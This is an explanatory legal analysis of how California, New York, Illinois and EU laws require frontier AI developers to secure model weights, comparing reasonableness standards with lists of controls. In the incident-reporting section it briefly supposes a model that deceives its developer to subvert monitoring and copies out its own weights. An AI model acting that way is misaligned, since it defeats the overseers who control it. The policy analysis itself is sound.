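# Reasonableness standards and enumerated controls in laws on AI model weight security

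## What is a reasonableness standard, and what is a list of controls?

Laws in California and the European Union now deal with how the companies that build the most capable AI models protect their model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. A legislature that wants developers to prevent this can write the duty in roughly two ways. A reasonableness standard requires "reasonable" protection and leaves a court or regulator to decide later whether a company's protection qualified. A list of enumerated controls names the measures a company must have in place, such as encryption. Few laws are purely one or the other. US state laws on weight security usually apply only to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, typically 10^26 operations.

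### Model weights and why their theft matters

A large AI model is a fairly small program plus an enormous file of numbers, called weights, which largely determine what the model can do. Training adjusts the weights, and it is expensive. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model from scratch would take the training data, the computing power and the developer's own methods, but according to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only two things. The first is computing power to run the model, which cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second is knowledge of the architecture, the layout of the model's calculations, which many employees know and which a thief might work out from the weights.

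The loss is also permanent. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a company can reset stolen passwords, but a developer can't disable a stolen copy of its weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the same problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Websites can take copies down, but nobody can recall the copies already on private machines, and users can retrain the models to remove their safeguards. Stolen weights would probably be worse, since closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or customers to lose.

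How much worse is debatable. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so the lead a thief gains shrinks each month. But for a government trying to catch up, or a criminal who wants an ability that no public model has yet, a lead of a few months may be reason enough to steal the weights.

According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none have occurred. Security specialists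 use the term "advanced persistent threat" for a skilled, well-resourced attacker, often a state, that pursues a target over a long period, and RAND notes that most operations by such attackers run for years before anyone discovers them.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to state intelligence services. Irregular is an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as attacking software that nobody has updated. Others work through people, by bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired.

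The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights. The Chinese outlet Ifeng later reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, warned investors that people with false identities apply for its jobs and that it expects more of them.

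State attackers are the hardest case for a law. A government that has already built its hacking tools can use them on one more company with little extra effort. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that AI companies face state threats that none of them can deal with alone. Companies lack the classified intelligence that governments have, and Bengio and colleagues expect some defences, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years. A law can hardly punish a company for every loss to such an attacker. It has to separate the losses the company should have prevented from those it could not have, and a drafter may well not know in advance how to tell them apart.

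Copying weights is different from distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains a new model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, say Chinese companies do this to American models. The weights never leave the developer's machines, so a duty to prevent their theft does not obviously cover distillation, although RAND includes it among its 38 routes of attack.

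### Two ways to write the duty

A reasonableness standard for weights might read, in full:

> A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent the theft of its model weights.

A list of controls might read:

> A developer shall encrypt every stored copy of its model weights, require multi-factor authentication from anyone who opens them, and keep a record of each access for three years.

(Multi-factor authentication is a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, besides the password.)

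An engineer with authorized access to the weights might take a bribe and steal a copy. If the law lists encryption, authentication and record-keeping as the required controls, a developer that had all three complied, and the case ends there. Under a reasonableness standard, a court would also ask whether a careful developer would have let one person copy the whole file, or would have noticed several terabytes of data being moved. Another developer might keep its weights in a guarded room, on a machine with no network connection, but keep no records. It would violate the list even if nothing were ever stolen, but whether it violated the standard would be unclear until someone brought a case.

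The two clauses differ in when they get their content. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines rules and standards by this difference. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. The drafter of the list therefore has to think of the bribed engineer in advance. The drafter of the standard can leave that case to a judge, but then the developer has to guess what the judge will think. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates this question of timing from the question of detail. A list can be very crude ("encrypt the weights"), while a standard can become quite intricate once courts have applied it for thirty years and lawyers can read the decisions.

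The word "reasonable" takes some of its meaning from the law of negligence, where a court compares what somebody did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. In the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a man stacked hay close to his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire, which it did. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment, but the court held that this was no defence. An AI company that sincerely did its best could lose for the same reason if its best fell short of what a careful developer would have done.

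Courts have also moved between the two forms on a single question. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that a driver at a railroad crossing who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later the same court heard the case of a driver who would have gained nothing by getting out and might have put himself in danger, since a train could arrive while he walked back to his truck. Justice Benjamin Cardozo returned the question of care to the jury. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference for law students, uses the two cases as its example and suggests Holmes might have replied that drivers like Cardozo's are exceptions and that a rule is more predictable than a jury. A rule that developers must encrypt their weights would raise the same dispute. It would nearly always be right, but a developer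 that kept its weights on a machine in a guarded room could argue that it was an exception.

### Forms in between

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, lists securing model weights as one of nine safety practices. It separates how specific a requirement should be from who should specify it. Most requirements that are neither a pure standard nor a pure list can be explained by the choice of who specifies them.

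- A general duty with an illustrative list requires adequate protection and then names some measures as examples; the EU comes close to this, with a broad duty in Article 55(1)(d) of its AI Act and measures such as access controls and simulated attacks in a separate Code of Practice, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes.
- A framework duty obliges a company to write, publish and follow its own security framework, with no legal minimum for what the framework contains.
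- A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it followed a named security standard.
- A duty to meet an outside standard makes it compulsory to comply with a document that some other body writes and updates, such as a technical standards institute.

California chose a framework duty in SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The published framework must explain, among other things, how the company secures the weights of models it has not released, according to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the companies' plans. The company's own judgment sets the measure, much as the hay-owner's lawyers wanted, but the company has to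 publish that judgment and follow it. The Act also contains more general language, but in a statement of intent, which says that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

A safe harbor is most useful alongside a reasonableness standard, because a company that cannot predict what "reasonable" will mean has a reason to follow the standard the safe harbor names and avoid that uncertainty.

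### Who enforces the duty, and what a court can order

Three kinds of enforcer matter in the United States. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues on behalf of the public. A regulatory agency such as the Federal Trade Commission investigates companies and brings its own cases, many of which end in a settlement. A private plaintiff, a person or company that claims the violation harmed them, can sue only where a statute or the ordinary law of negligence allows it.

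The remedies they can ask for also differ. A penalty is money the offender pays the government for breaking the law, whether or not anyone lost anything by it. Damages are money for the injured party, who has to prove both the injury and that the violation caused it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys can be held in contempt.

In the case of the bribed engineer, an attorney general with power to seek penalties would have to show a breach, but not that it harmed anyone. However, the government might be penalizing the company for failing to meet a standard that nobody had written down at the time, and US constitutional law requires fair notice, meaning that people must be able to tell what the law demands before the state punishes them. A plaintiff who wants damages has a harder job. If someone used the stolen model to help attack a hospital's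 systems two years later, the hospital would have to show that the attackers used that copy, that they could not have done the same with a model anyone can download, and that better security would have stopped the theft. The developer is the most obvious loser from the theft, but it cannot sue itself. Damages suits have done much to define careful conduct in other fields, but there may be very few over stolen weights.

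When a US court enforces a reasonableness standard through an injunction, the order can look much like a list of controls, even though the legislature chose not to write one. Federal rules of procedure require the court to describe in reasonable detail what the injunction demands, so the order has to specify measures and cannot simply tell a company to be reasonable.

### Where "reasonable" gets its content

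US law has more than twenty years of such cases on the security of personal data. Regulators have settled with companies after breaches, customers have sued, states have passed statutes of varying detail, and industry bodies have published standards that lawyers can cite in court. A company can now get a fairly definite answer about what reasonable protection of credit-card numbers involves.

It is much less clear that anyone could give that answer for weights. There is no publicly known theft to litigate over, there are too few developers for much common practice to compare a defendant with, and some of the attackers are governments. The main question about any law that requires reasonable protection of weights is therefore what would define "reasonable", and whether the sources that defined it for personal data exist for weights or could be adapted to them. California's legislature faced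 a version of this question in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill that made the word "reasonable" central to a developer's duties. The governor vetoed the bill.

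## What did SB 1047 require under the word "reasonable"?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California legislature passed it at the end of August. It would have applied to developers of "covered models", initially those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Most of the bill dealt with the danger that a model might help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and one sentence covered the duty to keep the model secure.

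### The cybersecurity clause

Section 22603(a)(1) of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training began, when there were no finished weights to steal. The terms "administrative", "technical", and "physical" come from older federal rules on customer data. Background checks are an administrative protection, encryption is a technical one, and a locked server room is a physical one. A developer therefore could not rely on good software and neglect physical security, but the three terms settle very little beyond that.

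The bill required these protections in order to prevent "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model. A hacker who breaks in and copies the weights has plainly gained unauthorized access. An engineer who is bribed to copy them is a harder case, because the engineer had permission to open the file. A court would probably have called the copying misuse, although in AI policy "misuse" more often means a customer getting a model to help with a crime. "Post-training modifications" covered further training and the removal of safeguards, which a thief might well try after stealing the weights.

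The words "theft" and "model weights" do not appear in SB 1047's security duty. Both appear in the bill's definition of a safety incident, which a developer would have had to report to the attorney general within 72 hours, so a court probably would not have interpreted the security duty to exclude theft.

The clause covered the model and any copies or modified versions "controlled by the developer". If a model had leaked through a customer with early access, as Mistral's did, the developer could have argued that it no longer controlled the customer's copy. The attorney general could have replied that handing over a copy without strict conditions was a failure to protect the original.

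Protections also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", so a model that could help design a pathogen would have needed more protection than one that could not. These risks included those "from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill's definition of advanced persistent threats covered physical intrusion and deception as well as hacking. A developer could hardly have argued in its defense that private companies aren't expected to plan for a foreign intelligence service.

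The mention of such attackers raises the standard considerably without naming a single control. It can also conflict with the word "reasonable". If a state wants the weights badly enough, the protection appropriate to the risk might be a sealed facility with its own hardware, which would be very expensive and slow research down, and which the developer would call unreasonable. Read literally, the bill required protections to be both reasonable and appropriate, so a developer that could find none that were both could not lawfully start training. I doubt a court would have gone that far. More likely, it would have let cost limit what the risk demanded, and the mention of state attackers would have raised that limit.

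### Where the word would have found its content

A judge with only that sentence would have had little to go on, but other parts of the bill would have helped.

The most important requirement was that the developer write a "safety and security protocol" before training. Section 22603(a)(3)(B) required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. For example, a rule that two named employees must approve every copy of the weights would meet this standard, but a promise to "take security seriously" would not. The protocol also had to explain how the developer would implement the section's safeguards, including the cybersecurity protections. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted version.

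Each developer would thus have written its own list of controls, and the law would have held it to that list. The protections also had to be reasonable, so following a weak list would not have been enough. *Guide to SB 1047*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, describes an imaginary protocol in which Meta promises only to laugh at safety and security. That document would have met the bill's definition of a protocol but failed its requirements.

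Under section 22603(i), a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency), California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setters in meeting its obligations. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the bill's standard as including adherence to NIST safety standards. But under the final text, a developer could consider a NIST document, reject part of it for a good reason and still comply. thezvi called "shall consider" a weak standard and took the clause to mean that such guidance helps determine what is reasonable.

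SB 1047 would have added section 11547.6(f) to the Government Code, requiring the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, including "more specific components of, or requirements under," the developer's duties. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for an expert in critical infrastructure cybersecurity, would have had to approve it. The agency could have used this power to publish something very close to a list of controls for weights, but the list would still have been guidance. The bill called for "binding" rules in one neighbouring provision, on how to conduct audits, but did not use that word for this guidance.

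SB 1047 required developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2026. The auditor had to examine compliance with all of section 22603, describe any failings and recommend improvements, and the developer had to publish a redacted report. The audits would have produced an annual written judgment on each developer's security, even if nobody had stolen anything. That matters more for weights than for personal data, because there may be no weight thefts to litigate over.

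Last, section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- how good the developer's protocol was;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

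The comparison with other developers would have given a court concrete evidence, but with perhaps half a dozen companies to compare, it might have shown only that all were careless in the same way. Because the factors were not conclusive, the court could still have found against a developer that was no worse than its rivals.

### How the wording changed

The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and the early versions had quite different security requirements. The March text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed, did not use "reasonable" in its cybersecurity clause. It required protections appropriate to the risks, including protections to prevent theft of the weights and their "inadvertent release or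 escape" from the developer's custody. It also required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included guidance from NIST and a new state office, industry best practices, and standards from standard-setting organisations.

That was a duty to meet outside standards, but it was unclear which ones. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) complained of "confusing and infeasible requirements". A coalition of trade associations that it led told the committee that nobody knew what would count as an industry best practice or a standard-setting organisation, and that California should wait until the US AI Safety Institute finished its work. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended because it was not yet possible to specify the right guidelines or name the bodies that would write them.

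In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee called the language of SB 1047 "arguably overly vague." It added that reasonableness, though common in negligence law, appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that the whole was hard to interpret. The committee wanted concrete benchmarks, partly to help developers and partly so that prosecutors could hold developers to them.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed replacing the duty to implement guidance with a duty to consider it. This addressed the complaint about vagueness only by making the guidance non-binding, so developers would no longer have to work out which guidance they had to follow. The same amendments cut the phrase about theft and escape of the weights. The committee's analysis described its smaller wording changes as clarifications, but the cut made the clause less clear about protecting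 weights.

The best-known change came in August, when amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". Until then, the developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill said only that this meant less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the sponsors' reasons for the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*: models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law. A developer might be unable to give assurance about how a model will turn out, however hard it worked, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's own conduct. thezvi considered the change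 a relaxation and reported that Anthropic was behind many of the August amendments.

The same round of amendments added the four factors. The word "reasonable" was also added to the cybersecurity clause sometime between the June draft and the August 22 text, which has the same clause as the final bill.

SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quoted one critic who asked of reasonable care, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Under the final text, a court would have decided in a case brought by the attorney general, and the board would only have approved guidance and rules. The magazine also reported the objection that the bill was "premature" because AI models had no standard security frameworks yet. This objection is harder to answer, because a duty to consider best practices gives developers little help if few such practices exist.

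Supporters mostly defended the word by comparing it with the alternatives. thezvi conceded that "reasonable" ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide after hearing experts, but argued that developers would like the other options less. Those were a government checklist of tests and precautions, or liability for any harm, however careful the developer had been. This argument seems right to me for AI safety in general, but it is weakest for security, where a checklist of basic measures is easier to imagine than it is for, say, testing whether a model could help build a weapon.

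### Do the four factors reach the cybersecurity clause?

The factors applied to whether a developer "exercised reasonable care as required in Section 22603". That section's cybersecurity clause requires "reasonable" protections but does not mention care. Other paragraphs of the section use the phrase "reasonable care", including those on the protocol, safeguards before release and "other appropriate measures" against critical harm.

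A developer accused of poor security might have wanted the factors to apply if it had a good protocol and had followed it. The attorney general could have objected that when a legislature uses two different phrases in one section, courts usually presume that it meant two different things. The phrases also differ in practice. A developer might take care in choosing its contractors and checking their work, yet still have poor protections because a badly configured server exposes the weights.

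The drafting history suggests an accident, however. Calvin described the August change as replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill, but the cybersecurity clause had never contained "reasonable assurance". Whoever added "reasonable" to that clause did so separately and may not have thought about the factors. The text also gives the developer some support. The duty to take reasonable care over "other" appropriate measures comes at the end of a list that begins with cybersecurity, which suggests that the drafters saw the whole list as one effort. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

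I think a court would have looked at the factors either way. They were only "relevant", and a judge deciding whether protections were reasonable would want to know what the developer had promised and what its competitors did. On the narrow reading, though, the developer could not have insisted that the court consider them. The other provisions raise no such doubt, since the duty to consider guidance covered every obligation in the chapter, and the audits and the state guidance covered all of section 22603.

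### What a violation would have cost

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill for a breach of the security duty. The civil penalty for a first violation could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. The cap for later violations was 30%. A model trained from scratch came under the bill only if its training cost more than $100 million, so the lowest caps for such a model were about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

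The penalty could be imposed only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or if it created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The sponsors accepted that limit in August in response to worries about premature enforcement. thezvi considered it a big compromise, and a rather scary one when the harm might be catastrophic.

For stolen weights, the limit may have mattered less than it seems. Weights are valuable and secret, and a court could well have treated them as property. If so, poor security that let somebody steal them would have caused a theft of property, and the attorney general would not have had to wait for the thief to hurt anyone. The developer would have answered that the legislature had other people's property in mind and did not mean to fine the victim of a theft. The text slightly favors the attorney general,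 because it refers to bodily harm to "another human" but puts no similar limit on whose property counts.

Where security was poor but nobody had stolen anything, the state could have sought a penalty only by showing an imminent threat. Otherwise it could have asked for an injunction, which, as Calvin noted, requires a threat of irreparable injury under California law. Losing weights permanently is a fairly strong example of such an injury. The attorney general could also have sought uncapped damages, and the bill left existing law in place, so an injured person could still have sued for negligence.

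### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, so in his view it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not cite vagueness as a reason for the veto, and the message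 did not discuss the cybersecurity clause or the word "reasonable". Newsom accepted that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California might have to act alone.

This does not mean the governor approved of the wording, because a veto message gives only the reasons a governor chooses to publish. Opponents had been complaining about unclear duties since the spring. In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that the criticisms contradicted one another, faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised them while there was still time to amend it.

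thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, remarked that most of what the bill required was to have a policy, tell the public what it is and follow it. That part came back a year later in SB 53, without the duty to have reasonable protections.

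## What do US frontier AI laws now require for model weights?

New York and Illinois have since followed California in requiring developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

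All three laws impose the framework duty only on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer (the usual threshold is 10^26 operations) that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. None of the laws would require a start-up with billions from investors, a very capable model and few paying customers to describe how it guards its weights.

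### The wording on weights

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same wording. The New York State Assembly's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

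| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to describe | "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic | As in California |
| Topic covering weights | "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Same words | Same words |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
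| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The mention of insiders makes explicit what SB 1047 had left to inference, that the topic includes an engineer who takes a bribe and copies the weights. The word "unreleased" is less clear. Companies sell access to most closed models while keeping the weights on their own machines. The natural reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, so the clause covers those models. But all three laws also require a report that gives "the release date of the frontier model", where release means launching the product, so a developer could argue that the weights of a launched model are no longer unreleased. A court would probably reject that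 argument because it would exclude the models a company depends on most. A federal bill avoids the problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

None of the three laws names an attacker that the developer must plan for, whereas SB 1047 mentioned advanced persistent threats. Legally, a framework designed to stop criminals and careless employees covers weight security as fully as one designed to stop a foreign intelligence service.

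### Describing safeguards and having them

Some commentary describes these laws as imposing a stronger duty than they do. In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an article for a professional association of privacy specialists, Nee writes that Illinois will require developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access from January 1, 2027. The framework duty starts a year later, and the statute does not require any particular safeguard, or safeguards of any particular strength. Summaries of the New York law similarly add the verb "implement". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists "implementing" cybersecurity practices where the statute lists only the practices. The New York State Senate's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, states that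 developers must "implement cybersecurity to prevent model theft".

These summaries are partly right. The statutes do use the word "implement", but they require a developer to implement the framework, which means carrying out whatever practices it describes. A developer with no practices would have nothing to describe, so each law does require some protection for model weights but lets the developer decide how much.

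An empty heading would not be enough, because all three laws define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. But a framework could state that employees open the weights with a password and that the company reviews its access list once a year. Those are cybersecurity practices, and the company could describe them honestly and follow them fully. An attorney general could argue that measures this weak are not practices "to secure" anything. That argument is difficult to make in California and New York, because both legislatures passed bills that called for "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and later enacted texts without that requirement.

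Another of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer can comply by describing a very light approach to standards, but if it promises to meet a named standard, that promise binds it like any other part of the framework. New York also repeats California's statement of intent about due care, which imposes no duty. Illinois has no equivalent statement.

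New York may be able to require a little more through regulation. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office would have trouble justifying a rule that every developer must encrypt its weights, because the act contains no such requirement. It could more easily define the act's phrase "in detail", for example by requiring each framework to state who can copy the weights, who approves a copy and how the company would notice an unapproved one. Each developer would still choose its own answers but would have to publish them.

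### How New York dropped "reasonable"

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different security provision. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The act's definition required the protocol to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". A document describing weak protections would not have counted as a protocol, so a developer would have been in breach even if it followed that document. A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up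 to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments repealed and replaced the whole article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that California's wording replaced much of the text, but several of New York's provisions survived. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

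The aim was therefore to match California, and New York removed the "reasonable" clause along with the article that contained it. A court can still take the change as a sign that developers no longer owe reasonable protection under this act. But the change is poor evidence that the word had proved unworkable, because the state never applied it to anyone. There was also outside pressure for uniform laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul first signed the act after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI.

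The amended law is broader in one respect, because it also covers models that have not been deployed. The original law did not require a protocol until a developer was about to "deploy" a model. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model but excluded training and testing, so a thief could have taken a newly trained model before the developer had to have any protocol. The current framework applies to all of a developer's frontier models, and its clause on weights specifically covers unreleased ones.

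### What an attorney general can enforce

Only a state attorney general can sue for the penalties. In all three states, the grounds include failing to publish a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. Illinois adds failing to have an audit.

For weights, the duty to comply with the framework matters most. If a framework requires two named employees to approve every copy of the weights, and an engineer makes a copy alone, the developer has broken the law even if the copy never leaves the building. The attorney general does not have to prove harm, and good faith is not a defense. If the framework requires only "strong access controls", the attorney general must first persuade a judge that an engineer copying the weights alone violates that requirement.

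A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, though New York's "in detail" requirement discourages this, as does the embarrassment of publishing a vaguer framework than a competitor's. A developer can also change what it has promised, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. None of the laws sets a test that the justification must pass. The public may not see the part about weights, because a developer may redact what it needs to protect its cybersecurity. It must describe the nature of the redaction and keep the unredacted original for five years.

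No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The penalties apply only to large developers. These prohibitions cover statements made outside the framework, so a false claim about security in a blog post or a letter to a customer could violate them.

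The prohibition exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold. Suppose a company announces that nobody can export its weights without a second approval, but one misconfigured server allows exactly that. The statement was probably reasonable if the company had tested its servers and the test had missed the fault. If nobody had ever checked, it probably was not, even if the head of security sincerely believed it. A court would have to decide how much checking a careful AI company does, which is close to the kind of judgment the framework duty avoids. But the court would be judging only how well the company knew its own security. A company that admitted to weak security would not violate the prohibition.

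The exception also does not cover the duty to comply with the framework. The company with the misconfigured server might have made a reasonable statement but still failed to do what it promised in its framework.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the framework duty covers. The laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but they do not specify whether fifty unapproved copies of model weights count as one violation or fifty. None of the three penalty sections mentions injunctions, so the acts do not expressly let courts order specific security measures. Existing state law may still allow such orders, since all three acts leave other remedies in place. New York's first version expressly provided for injunctions, but the state deleted that power.

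An attorney general also has to find out that a developer broke its promise. Illinois will require audits. California and Illinois also protect employees who report a violation if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which could well include a security engineer who guards the weights. New York's amended article has neither an audit requirement nor a whistleblower section. The state's office in the Department of Financial Services can collect information and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

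### When a developer must report stolen weights

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the part of the definition about weights is identical in all three. It covers unauthorized access to the weights, modification of them or their exfiltration (copying them out of the company's systems), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Under this part of the definition, a developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft to any of the three states if no one had been killed or injured as a result.

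A developer might never have to report the theft of its model weights, because it may not find out that a later attack used the stolen copy. Read literally, the duty to warn an authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death doesn't cover the theft either. That duty applies when a "critical safety incident" poses the risk, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone isn't one.

A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. This part of the definition does not require injury. Oddly, a model that tricked its developer and copied out its own weights could therefore be reportable at once, while a spy's theft of the same file would not be reportable unless it caused injury.

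The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 use a second, wider definition, one that covers unauthorized access to weights that results in injury or in property damage or loss. That definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the company's duty to report.

Earlier texts required more, with both SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act listing theft, inadvertent release and escape of the weights as reportable incidents. That version of the RAISE Act required a report within 72 hours if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Because the current laws require an injury, developers do not have to report every minor lapse in access control. But for the same reason, the anonymized summaries that the states will publish each year, starting with California's in 2027, are unlikely to contain much about how weights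 get stolen or which protections failed.

### What the Illinois auditor must judge

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require that the review take place on its premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

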